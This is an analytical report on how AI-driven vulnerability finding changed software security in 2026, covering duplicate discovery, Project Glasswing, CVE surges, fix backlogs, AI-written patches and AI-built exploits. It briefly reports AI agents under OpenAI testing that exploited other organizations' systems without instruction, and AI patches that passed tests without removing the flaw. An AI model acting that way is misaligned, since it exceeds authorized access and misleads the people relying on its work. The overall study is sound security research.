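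The two studies counted different things. RAND studied flaws held by a group that wanted to keep exploiting them and so had reason to prefer flaws that others would struggle to find. RAND could also count a rediscovery only if it became public. Herr and colleagues used reports sent to the makers of popular software such as Firefox, Chrome and Android. Many people search those programs for flaws, some hoping for a reward, and the flaws that are easiest to find produce the most duplicate reports.

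RAND's figure is more relevant to openness because it measures how often other people's discoveries expose flaws that someone is keeping secret. At that rate, an attacker with 100 secret flaws would still have about 75 after five years. Herr and colleagues mostly measured how often honest searchers find the same flaws. Their rate is a poor guide to how many flaws a careful attacker would lose, but it may be more useful for less selective attackers, who use the same tools as everyone else and take whatever they find.

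### Do AI models find the same flaws?

The duplicate reports that overwhelmed Linux's security list suggest that AI makes searches overlap more, but a study by the security vendor Echo suggests the opposite. According to Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, Echo gave the same code from three popular open-source projects to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.3. After Echo removed duplicates and false alarms, 121 possible flaws remained. Of these, one was found by all three models, 20 by two models and 100 by only one.

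Echo has an interest in showing that defenders need more help, and it did not name the projects because it was still reporting the flaws to their owners. But DEEPBINARY, the test of AI agents on parts of the Windows kernel, gave a similar result. The seven models in its main comparison found 70 distinct flaws that still worked on a version of Windows nine months newer, and only 16 of these were found by more than one model.

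The models often read the same code without noticing the same flaws. They made 110 separate discoveries of those 70 flaws. Kim and colleagues found that in 77 cases, another model had looked at the faulty function by the same point in its own search but never reported a flaw there. All six other models looked at one function early on and missed a flaw that GLM 5.3 reported there much later. Repeated searches by the same model also turned up different flaws. Across 11 runs with various tools, GPT-6 Sol found 58 surviving flaws that appeared in only one of those runs and in no other model's search.

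The Linux reports and these studies are compatible, because duplicate discoveries become common when enough people search. Suppose any one searcher has a 1% chance of finding a flaw. Two searchers will almost never both find it, but among 100 searchers there is a 63% chance that at least one will and about a 26% chance that two or more will. AI increases the number of searchers, so a flaw that would once have stayed secret for years may no longer do so. According to Lbath and colleagues, in October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in PHP within six weeks, and attempts to exploit it began before the agreed date for publishing the details. Those attackers may have found the flaw themselves or learned of it from a leak.

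Anyone searching for flaws might find the one an attacker is relying on, not just one rival model. The best evidence comes from DEEPBINARY, in which models made 64 discoveries of the most serious kinds. Nine months of Microsoft's updates stopped 54 of these from working, in 48 cases by repairing the flaw the model had reported. The updates stopped only 20 of the 70 discoveries that could merely crash the machine. An attacker who had found the same flaws in December 2025 would have lost most of the serious ones by September 2026.

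That is a much faster loss than RAND's 5.7% a year. The comparison is rough, since several models sometimes found the same flaw and RAND's collection contained working exploits rather than crashes. But it suggests that fixes can deprive an AI-equipped attacker of serious flaws even when individual models find few of the same ones. The result also comes from closed code, where the owner has the source and can pay for the search. A volunteer project would need outsiders to do much of that work.

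### How many are left?

The same test allows a rough estimate of the total number of flaws. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, putting them back, and seeing what share of a second catch has marks. Here the first catch is the 228 flaws that Microsoft fixed in those parts of Windows over the nine months, and the second is the roughly 128 distinct flaws that the seven models found. Of the models' flaws, 58, or about 45%, were among Microsoft's 228. If Microsoft fixed the same share of all the flaws, the total would be about 500. Microsoft and the models had found about 300 of these between them, leaving about 200. Further runs with GPT-6 Sol found another 76.

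The true number is higher if both sides mostly found the easy flaws, and lower if Microsoft knew of some harmless crashes and chose not to fix them. Better tools will also find flaws that neither side could have found in 2026. Still, a large company can substantially reduce a stock of several hundred flaws.

Lbath and colleagues have found no sign yet in public records that old flaws are running out, though the evidence is limited. They counted severe flaws at least ten years old in the Linux kernel, Windows, open-source packages and other software with dated releases. From July to October 2026, people reported these flaws 6 to 11 times as often per month as in 2025. Most of this increase came from the general rise in reports, and old flaws' share of the total grew by only 6 to 9 percentage points. Outside the Linux kernel, the age of a flaw is known for only 2% to 3% of records.

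This doesn't show that flaws are plentiful, because a stock that is falling quickly also produces many reports at first. Suppose that a program has 1,000 flaws, programmers add 200 a year, and defenders fix a fifth of the existing flaws each year. The stock stays at 1,000. AI then enables defenders to fix four fifths of them each year:

| | Before AI | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
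| **Programmers add 200 flaws a year** | | | | | |
| Fixes during the year | 200 | 800 | 320 | 224 | 200 |
| Flaws left at the end | 1,000 | 400 | 280 | 256 | 250 |
| **Programmers add 400 a year once AI arrives** | | | | | |
| Fixes during the year | 200 | 800 | 480 | 416 | 400 |
| Flaws left at the end | 1,000 | 600 | 520 | 504 | 500 |

Both cases have 800 fixes in the first year, so the size of the surge is a poor guide to how many flaws will eventually remain. In the second case, the number of fixes never returns to its old level, yet the program still ends up with half as many flaws as before. Finding fewer flaws with the same amount of searching would be a better sign of depletion, but public records don't include how much searching people do.

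### Will the surge pass?

ISRG, the nonprofit behind the web security service Let's Encrypt, expects well-resourced projects to remove many of their existing flaws, possibly as many as 95% by the end of 2026. It reasons that any program has a finite number of flaws and that each fix leaves one fewer. Its main example is Firefox, which it describes as "cleaning house" with AI. It thinks that Firefox and Chrome probably added flaws at about the same rate, but that Chrome had far more money to find them, and that AI is now helping Firefox catch up. ISRG also mentions a few carefully built and tested projects in which AI models don't find much, so a program can have few flaws that current tools can find.

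The 95% is a guess by an outside organization, and nobody knows how many flaws Firefox had to begin with. A reduction that large would help a great deal but wouldn't stop every attacker. In the example of 100 flaws, if defenders fixed 95, an attacker who had independently found ten would still have about a 42% chance of having at least one that worked. ISRG also expects most projects that can't or won't do such audits to be extremely vulnerable.

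As flaws are fixed, the remaining ones also become more valuable. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (Schneier on Security, 2026) predicts that AI will eliminate the obvious flaws first, leaving subtle ones that take more computing power to find. Attackers with enough computing power may then save the flaws they find for important targets, as intelligence agencies do now. Ordinary criminals would therefore lose more than governments as the supply of flaws shrinks.

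The strongest argument against a lasting decline in flaws is that programmers keep adding them, as ISRG accepts. Some fixes are also incomplete. Lbath and colleagues cite an earlier study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the flaw. AI may add more flaws by letting people produce much more code. In April 2026, Schneier on Security judged that programs people had AI write on demand were generally full of vulnerabilities, though it expected the models to improve.

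ISRG proposes having AI check every change before a project accepts it. The low overlap between the flaws that different models find suggests using more than one. In Echo's study, a full search of the three projects cost about $303 with Mythos, $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 with GLM-5.3, so adding the two cheaper models to Mythos raised the total cost by only about a sixth.

Developers can also prevent whole classes of flaws by using languages that rule out common memory errors. As Google adopted such languages for Android, the share of Android vulnerabilities caused by memory errors fell from 76% in 2019 to below 20% in 2025, according to figures that Lbath and colleagues cite. Preventing a flaw protects users even if defenders would never have found it.

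## Who has gained from cheap code reading so far?

Two studies from November 2026 measure what has changed since AI made it cheap to search code for flaws. Lbath and colleagues examined the whole public catalogue of CVE records. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared companies that had early access to a powerful model with companies that did not. Both studies found large gains for software owners and no visible gain yet for attackers. Neither set out to compare open code with closed code, so their results are only indirect evidence about openness.

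### More than twice as many records

The number of new CVE records more than doubled in 2026 and kept rising through the year, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. Lbath and colleagues found increases in every class of vulnerability and at about two thirds of the organizations that issue the most records.

| Measure | Before | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE records, January to October | 39,638 (2025) | 89,749 |
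| Yearly growth in owners' records for their own software | At most 1.3 times (2019 to 2025) | 2.8 times |
| Share of records rated critical or high | 46% (2025) | 56% (July to October) |
| Different finders credited, January to October | 3,987 (2025) | 10,326 |
| Share of credits that went to first-time finders | 51% (2025) | 70% |

Few records list an AI system as the finder, although AI is the obvious explanation. There were 2,290 such records in the first ten months of 2026, up from 268 in 2025, but they made up less than 3% of all records in every quarter. Most records don't list any tool, so the true share must be higher, but nobody knows by how much.

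The rise in severity is also hard to attribute to AI, because the share of flaws rated critical or high (at least 7 out of 10) had already been rising for years. Among a fixed set of issuers, it was 38% in 2023, 42% in 2024, 46% in 2025 and 57% in July to October 2026. The share rose even within the same issuers and the same types of flaw. Records that credit AI were about as severe as other records from the same issuers, which suggests that AI is not especially good at finding serious flaws, though it probably helped to find many of the others too. The maintainer of curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, reports seeing mostly low and medium flaws.

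From 2022 to 2025, the share of credits that went to first-time finders fell every year as an established group did more of the finding. In 2026 it jumped to 70%. That figure is imperfect because only 43% of the year's records name a finder, and an experienced researcher who adopts a new online name counts as a newcomer. The effect of new names is probably small. When Mosk matched names and accounts in a separate database of about 41,000 finders, he could merge only 814 names, into 712 people. The jump suggests that people without an established record can now find real vulnerabilities, which Raymond's argument depends on. But whatever has made the work easier for honest newcomers could also make it easier for criminals.

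Lbath and colleagues suggest that code owners have gained the most. Since 2022, records from third parties, such as researchers and bug bounty programs (which pay outsiders for valid reports), had grown faster than those from owners. This reversed in 2026, when owners' records rose 2.8 times and third parties' only 1.6 times. Owners could always read their own code, so the sudden rise in their records suggests they have a better way of searching it.

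A weakness of this inference is that the organization that issues a record often didn't find the flaw. If an outsider reports a flaw in Windows, Microsoft issues the record, and it counts as an owner's record. A study of owners' gains therefore has to trace who found each flaw, as Mosk did.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could search their own software and open-source software for flaws. The twelve launch partners were Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, the chip and network companies NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. Many of them had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in credits for using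 the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. IBM joined in May, and in June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations, which it did not name.

Independent researchers did not get Mythos Preview, and neither did companies controlled from China or Russia, which Anthropic's terms bar from all its models. They could use other AI, but it was considerably weaker. On a US government test of how well models write exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, and GLM-5.2, one of the best Chinese models, scored 21.4. Glasswing therefore gave some defenders the kind of head start that, in Anderson's model, can spare them a period when attackers find vulnerabilities easily.

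Mosk measured the effect using difference-in-differences. Suppose a firm with access published 30 flaws a month before the launch and 90 a month afterwards. Some of that increase might have happened anyway, because public AI models were improving and people were searching harder. If firms without access went from 10 flaws a month to 15 over the same period, the general trend accounts for a 1.5-fold increase. The firm with access had a threefold increase, so access accounts for the remaining doubling. The method works only if both groups would have grown at the same proportional rate without the program.

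Mosk's main comparison covers the 13 named Glasswing firms and 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026. The Glasswing firms increased their disclosures by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, which is roughly 36 vulnerabilities a month for each firm on top of an earlier average of 29.

The number of flaws that could do a lot of damage rose about two and a half times, so the increase was not just in trivial ones. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, rose about as much as those that a crash or a crafted input can reveal. The firms also don't seem to have been releasing a backlog of old reports, which would have raised the median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the record. That time fell from 75 days to 22.

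### How much was due to access?

Anthropic chose some of the largest software makers in the world as participants. The Chinese firms were much smaller, and five of them (Tenda, TOTOLINK, Huawei, TP-Link and Foxit) accounted for about two thirds of their group's vulnerabilities. They also work under Chinese regulations that require companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days and restrict what anyone may tell foreign organizations. Mosk found no sign that these rules or their effects changed around the launch, and he found no effect when he repeated the analysis with an imaginary launch one year earlier. These findings make the comparison more credible, but they don't rule out that something else happened to large American firms in spring 2026.

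Better public AI may explain part of the estimated effect of Mythos Preview. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and Chinese firms could not use either model. When Mosk allowed for a separate jump in February, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview fell from about 120% to about 63%. This correction may be too large, since some partners already had Mythos Preview in March.

The estimate also depends heavily on the comparison group and on how firms are weighted. Mosk compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms outside China, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel, and found an effect of only about 40%. He had to stop that comparison in May, before any of the 26 could have joined through the expansion, so it leaves out the months with the most disclosures. With a method that gives more weight to firms with many vulnerabilities, the Glasswing firms' disclosures more than tripled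 relative to the Chinese firms'. Access to a better model very probably helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Oracle, which was not a named participant, went from 28 disclosures per month before the launch to over 700 per month from June to September, and Mosk could not tell whether it had access by then.

All these figures measure how much Mythos Preview helps compared with other AI tools, not compared with using no AI. They also count only the flaws that firms chose to publish, and the firms may have found far more. Anthropic said that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most still undisclosed, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month.

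### Who found the extra flaws?

The Glasswing firms' own security teams increased their finds eightfold, but outsiders also reported many more flaws to those firms. These are monthly averages for one firm:

| Who found the flaw | Before access | After access | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's own team | 4 | 32 | 32% |
| Outsiders | 18 | 54 | 42% |
| Unknown | 7 | 30 | 26% |

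The owners' share rises to about two fifths if a flaw that the firm listed without crediting anyone counts as its own find. Even then, outsiders contributed about as much to the increase as the owners did. So the owners' teams gained the most, as Lbath and colleagues suspected, but much of the gain recorded as theirs was outsiders' work. Those outsiders used public tools and did not have Mythos Preview.

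Most of the new outside reports came from people with no recorded credit in 2024. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who had at least one credit that year. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it than expected, based on the record of researchers who had never worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many flaws in other companies' code, and they were no less likely to be active in a given month. Mosk concludes that they moved from code whose owners now had a stronger tool to code whose owners did not.

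This would help software whose owners had no access, since it would get some of the attention that the Glasswing firms no longer needed. But the decline is small, at about one fewer flaw every two years for the 981 researchers who had worked mostly on the Glasswing firms' code. Their finds there had also been gradually falling during 2025, so part of the decline may be unrelated to the launch. Mosk doesn't report whether the code they moved to was open or closed.

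### The same attacks among more flaws

More disclosures could have helped attackers, since every published flaw is a possible target until users install the fix. Mosk checked this against two catalogues of exploited flaws, one from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and one from the security firm VulnCheck. Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. That share then fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms.

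Attackers exploited about 6.5 flaws a month across all the Glasswing firms both before and after the launch, counting flaws exploited within three months of publication. The share of published flaws that attackers exploited fell because the firms published more flaws. Suppose firms publish 350 flaws in a month and attackers exploit 5 of them, which is 1.4%. If the firms then publish 1,050 and attackers still exploit 5, the share drops to 0.5%, but users face as many exploited flaws as before.

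The result is mildly reassuring. Attackers were not using most of the extra flaws, and publishing them did not lead to a matching rise in attacks, even though the number of flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds. But Mosk calls the fall in the exploited share "suggestive rather than established". Only eight of the Chinese firms' flaws in the main window were exploited within three months. His counts rule out a doubling of attacks on the Glasswing firms, but not a moderate rise or fall.

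Mosk also did not find that early access prevented attacks. If the firms were finding flaws before attackers could use them, the number of zero-days in their products should have fallen, but it had not. It may still fall later, since attackers had probably prepared most of the zero-days they used in mid-2026 before the launch. Mosk could not observe whether users installed the fixes.

The wider records don't show faster attacks either. Lbath and colleagues found that, among flaws CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of their CVE record, the median delay between record and listing was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Each year, 24% to 30% of these flaws were listed by the day of their CVE record. Public exploit code took longer to appear in 2026, a median of five days, up from one or two days from 2020 to 2025.

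Estimates from Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, are more alarming. The average time between a patch and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 in 2023, and then to minus 7 in 2025, meaning that attacks began a week before the patch on average. Most of that fall came before AI systems were finding vulnerabilities in real software. Both results can be true, because a few attacks that began long before a patch can pull Mandiant's average below zero without changing the median much.

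These figures all measure how soon attacks came, not how many there were. The 2026 figure from CISA's list also covers only records up to mid-July, before the August release of an open-weight model with abilities close to those of Mythos Preview. It mostly describes a period when some defenders had the best tools and attackers did not.

### Open and closed code

Neither study divides its results into open and closed code. Lbath and colleagues counted vendors and open-source projects together as owners, and Mosk grouped companies by whether they had access. But the names of the organizations that issued the new CVE records show that the surge has reached both kinds of software. Six issuers produced two thirds of the increase. Two of them, Microsoft and Oracle, sell mostly closed software. Chrome and the Linux kernel have mostly or entirely public code, and GitHub issues records for open-source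 projects it hosts. The sixth, VulnCheck, issues records for other people's products.

Within Glasswing, Microsoft's disclosures rose from about 100 a month before the launch to 592 a month from June to September. Google's rose from 70 to 671, and its Chrome and Android products are built largely on public code. These are raw counts from two companies, but they fit the earlier evidence that staffing mattered more than openness, since both companies had the resources to search their own code thoroughly and fix what they found.

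The Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, was the only launch partner of its kind. Its disclosures rose from about 9 a month to 13 just after the launch, then fell back to between 9 and 10. This count is too incomplete to support much of a conclusion about whether open projects gained less from access than rich companies did. It comes to only about 300 records in almost three years, so it cannot include the Linux kernel, which has thousands.

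There is better evidence that outsiders are using AI to improve open code. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI analyzer from the security company AISLE has been credited with more than 280 CVE records in 78 open-source projects, including OpenSSL and curl. *TitanCA* (2026) describes another system that, by March 2026, had found 203 vulnerabilities that open-source developers then confirmed and fixed. The TitanCA team rated 35% of them critical, and 91% would be fairly simple to exploit. Anyone can do this kind of work on public code without asking the owner or analysing a binary.

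But these totals are small compared with 89,749 records, and outsiders aren't drawn only to public code. Their reports to the Glasswing firms, most of which sell closed products, tripled. Outside testing favors openness only if outsiders do more *extra* testing on open programs than on similar closed ones. In the extended version of Anderson's model, the threshold for this extra testing rises in proportion to the owner's own testing. The Glasswing teams' finds rose eightfold, which doesn't mean they did eight times as much testing, but does suggest that the threshold is rising at the companies with the best models.

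### Attackers with AI

Google's threat intelligence group investigates break-ins and monitors misuse of Google's AI models. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described the first zero-day exploit that the group believed attackers had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computers over the web. The attacker still needed a valid username and password. Criminals planned to use the exploit against many targets at once.

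The flaw was a logic error. A programmer had added an exception that treated something as trusted when it shouldn't have been. Fuzzers are poor at finding such errors because nothing crashes, but a language model can detect that one part of the code contradicts the purpose of another. If a model did find this flaw, it is a real case of attackers using AI to read public code and find a flaw before the code's owner did.

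The evidence that AI helped find the flaw is weaker than the evidence that it wrote the exploit. Google pointed to the script's textbook-style formatting, long explanatory comments and invented severity score, all typical of a language model's output. But a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the script. Google has high confidence that AI helped with both, partly because models are good at finding this kind of flaw. The attack seems to have failed. Google warned the tool's developers, who released a patch, and SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' own mistakes probably interfered with the exploit.

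Google's other examples don't depend on public source code. One group told Google's Gemini model to act as a security expert and help find flaws in router software the group had extracted from a device. Another, APT45, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published vulnerabilities and test exploits for them. A group with suspected links to China used AI agents to probe a Japanese technology company's systems. Closed code gave these targets little extra protection, because the attackers were working from a shipped product, a published flaw or a running system.

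Later reports describe wider use. Townsend's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) says that in September Google found both criminals and government-backed groups increasingly using AI to automate and enlarge their attacks. In November, Google reported an AI system that wrote and launched exploits with no human involved. Markovic's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) notes that the system attacked flaws that already had patches. This makes it better evidence that AI helps attackers exploit slow patching than that it helps them find new flaws. Google also has a commercial interest in these findings, since its short summary of the November ones, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), promotes its own AI security product.

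Lbath and colleagues mention other cases, including a campaign in which AI agents broke into hundreds of online shops at a cost of about $25 each. AI agents can also attack without help. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in other organizations' systems without being told to. But Lbath and colleagues know of no source that attributes a measurable share of all break-ins to AI agents. The public evidence consists of individual cases, which can't show how common such attacks are.

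### Attacks that nobody has noticed

Both studies measure attacks using catalogues that include only those someone detected and reported. Lbath and colleagues accept that, as a result, either defenders may have kept up with many more flaws, or attackers may be using AI in ways the catalogues miss. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, leans toward the second explanation. SecurityBrief UK quotes him as saying that for every zero-day his group can trace to AI, there are probably many more. He is in a good position to know, but he gave no estimate, and investigators often cannot tell whether AI helped to find a flaw.

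The catalogues miss some kinds of attack more than others. A criminal group that breaks into thousands of companies will soon attract attention, so the flat numbers are fairly good evidence that AI had not caused a wave of mass attacks by mid-2026. They are much weaker evidence about spies who use a secret flaw against a few chosen targets. Detection also varies by product. For exploited flaws in the Glasswing firms' products, the first public evidence of an attack typically appeared on the day of disclosure, partly because some of those firms have teams that watch for attacks. For Chinese products, many of them routers and cameras, that evidence appeared a median of 175 days after disclosure.

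Delays like these matter a great deal when the study period is only a few months. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2012 study that found zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average before anyone disclosed the flaw. If an attacker used AI to find a flaw and began exploiting it in May 2026, a delay of that length would keep the flaw out of the catalogues until March 2027.

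## Can fixes keep up, and do public fixes help attackers?

In Anderson's model, testing makes a program safer only when it leads to a fix. AI has made testing much cheaper and probably helped double the number of new CVE records in 2026, but most software owners do not seem to be fixing flaws any faster. Attackers can also learn from each fix where a flaw was. The value of publicity therefore depends on how soon a fix is ready and how soon users install it.

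### The time from report to fix

The Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities from researchers and reports them to the software's owner, gives owners 120 days to release a fix. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its advisories and found that the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the latest quarter is 148 days, which is past the deadline, but that figure covers only six weeks and 28 fixed flaws.

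The median fix time could stay steady even if owners were falling behind, because they may be working to the deadline and the figure leaves out flaws they never fix. Suppose a project receives 10 reports a month and fixes them all in about 100 days. If reports rise to 40 a month, it may fix the 10 most serious in about 100 days and never get to the other 30. The median would still be about 100 days, but three quarters of the reported flaws would stay open.

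Chrome seems to be keeping up. It fixed bugs reported by outsiders in a median of 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. It was faster when the report named an AI system as the finder, taking 16 to 26 days. But Google funds Chrome, and few open-source projects have similar funding.

### Reports that nobody fixes

The share of reports that lead to a fix shows the backlog better. Lbath and colleagues compared several programs that look for flaws in other people's software:

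| Program | How it reports flaws | Reports | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service | Through the project's own routine | 23,907 | 71% |
| Project Zero, a team of Google researchers | Selected reports | 376 | 93% |
| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent | Selected reports | 87 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain, an AI system | Selected reports | 62 | 58% |
| syzbot, which reports the Linux bugs that syzkaller finds | In bulk | 8,387 | 26% |
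| Patch the Planet, run by OpenAI with security firms | In bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, after review by an outside firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, without that review | In bulk | 3,216 | 5% |
| XBOW | In bulk | 1,060 | 12% |

Maintainers fixed 58% to 94% of selected reports but only 5% to 26% of those that arrived in bulk. Timing explains part of the gap. Maintainers had months or years to fix the flaws Project Zero reported from 2019 to 2021, while Anthropic sent some of its reports only days before the count. The programs also looked at different software and found flaws of different severity. Low fix rates for bulk reports predate AI, since syzbot's figure covers 2019 to 2023, though it counts only fixes made within 90 days. AI has increased the number of finders who can send reports in bulk.

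Unfixed reports weaken the case for open code. In the earlier example, openness had to attract 3,000 extra units of outside testing that led to fixes. If maintainers fix only a quarter of what the testers report, it takes 12,000 extra units, and if they fix 5%, it takes 60,000. Owners who search their own code can send the results straight to the people who will fix them. Lbath and colleagues found three vendors that had done this and were shipping fixes at many times their earlier rate.

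### curl and Linux

In 2025, most of the AI reports sent to curl were wrong, and only about 5% of all the reports it received were valid. In 2026, curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, described a high volume of good AI reports. That is better for curl's users, but it doesn't reduce his work, because a valid report needs a fix rather than just a reply.

Maintainers also still receive weak reports. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 34 published reports to curl from Anthropic's scanning service, which sends projects its findings without human review. Curl's maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low severity, and they had not yet assessed the other nine.

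The Linux kernel has many more developers, and they now fix far more flaws in each release. In August, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions, published a graph of how many flaws with CVE records each release fixed. The Russian site LINUX.ORG.RU reported in *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026) that the number averaged about 500 in the releases before Linux 7.0, passed 1,000 with that version and reached about 1,500 in version 7.2. These are flaws that developers removed, so the rise doesn't mean new versions are less safe.

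Maintainers described being "completely overwhelmed" by the work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reports that by November Torvalds saw signs that the worst might be over, though the latest test versions were still large. If he is right, Linux would be an example of a big open project surviving the surge, but it would be little evidence that a library with one maintainer could do the same.

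### Anthropic's waiting list

Those who find vulnerabilities also have backlogs. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (8 October 2026) reported more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source projects, of which people had reviewed only about 6,000. The company said it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check them.

By 2 November there were 37,966 candidates. Anthropic (2026) publishes the later steps on its disclosure dashboard:

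| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw that a model produced, before anyone has checked it. The firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed, but the rate may be lower for the rest because Anthropic sends the most serious findings for review first. The 94% also includes flaws that were already reported or that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Even so, thousands of real flaws are probably still awaiting review.

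VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, calls the results a "staggering failure". It counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in early September, although Anthropic had added almost 12,000 candidates since then. The ledger lists only about a fifth of the findings, which may be why its count is so far below the dashboard's 629. Duplicates in the ledger also rose from 2 to 1,670. A duplicate there is a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so the rise shows only that Claude models had reported many flaws more than once. VulnCheck misreads the rise when it suggests that other people found the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting for fixes.

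### Can AI write the fixes?

AI could shorten these queues if maintainers could trust the patches it writes. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested this for the password-manager company 1Password in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. They asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious flaws in open-source software, including Chrome, Linux and the mail server Exim. All six had needed complicated repairs and were new enough that the models were unlikely to have seen the real fix in training. They counted a patch as a success only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change how the program behaved.

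*AI patches fail to fix flaws, 1Password study finds* (Tarre, 2026) reports that 26.0% of 6,080 AI patches succeeded. Another 53.9% left the flaw in place, added a new one or did both. The remaining fifth presumably removed the flaw but changed the program in some other way. Some patches blocked only some routes to the flaw, and others added a check that let them pass the tests without removing the cause.

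The security firm Trail of Bits called the study misleading. The firm found that some prompts included instructions to apply the wrong fix or not to run tests, and that the models ran at their default reasoning setting instead of the highest. It also reviewed 3,067 of the patches and found that 86% blocked the exploit that came with the task. *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (Wheeler, 2026), a guide for developers, summarises both sides.

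Both figures can be right. Mierczuk and colleagues deliberately varied the accuracy of their instructions to imitate developers who misunderstand a flaw, so their 26.0% averages results from good and bad guidance. A careful developer should do better. But 86% is too generous, because a patch can block one exploit and leave other routes open, a mistake they often found. Their grades are also less certain than they look, because the two models that wrote the patches also graded them.

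Neither figure applies to simple flaws. Fixing Heartbleed, for example, took one length check, which a model would probably have got right. News reports often left out this limit, and so does the title of *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), an interview with one of the study's authors.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. The 1Password paper criticises two patches from Patch the Planet, in which Trail of Bits was OpenAI's partner. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, says the paper's three authors all came to 1Password from Trail of Bits. Hussain, who also used to work at Trail of Bits, found arithmetic errors in the paper and thought it ignored a lot of earlier research.

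Results from real projects are better than the 1Password figures, at least when people review the patches. By October 2025, Google's CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, and maintainers have accepted 69% of the patches from Patch the Planet, according to figures that Lbath and colleagues collected. OpenAI reports that only 0.53% of the fixes from a system it runs for partners had to be reverted. That low rate is good evidence that the fixes rarely break anything, but weaker evidence that they work, because nobody notices an incomplete security fix until someone bypasses it.

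The main work left is therefore review. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that anyone who understands a complex flaw well enough to judge an AI's patch could often have written the patch themselves. If so, AI will save maintainers a lot of time on simple flaws but much less on complex ones.

### What a fix reveals

Anyone who read the fix for Heartbleed could infer that older versions of OpenSSL didn't check a message's length. Attackers can learn from a closed program's fixes too, by comparing the old and new binaries.

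This work used to take experts weeks, which gave users time to install the update. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft fixed the flaw it used. In 2020 Mandiant looked at 25 flaws that attackers had exploited after a fix was available, and for 16 of them the attackers had taken a month or longer after the fix.

In June 2026, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* how much AI had shortened the time it takes to turn a fix into an exploit. They gave Claude Mythos Preview the fixes for 18 flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs programs in web pages, and for 21 flaws in the Windows kernel. For Firefox, the model had the changed source code. For Windows, it had only the binaries, Microsoft's public symbols and advisories, and the output of ordinary analysis tools.

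| | Firefox | Windows kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws the model could trigger | 14 | 18 |
| Working exploits | 8 | 8 |

The first Firefox exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. The Windows exploits, which gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, cost about $2,000 each in model usage. Microsoft had rated 14 of the Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and the model triggered 13 of them. Companies that use those ratings to decide which updates can wait may need to reconsider that practice.

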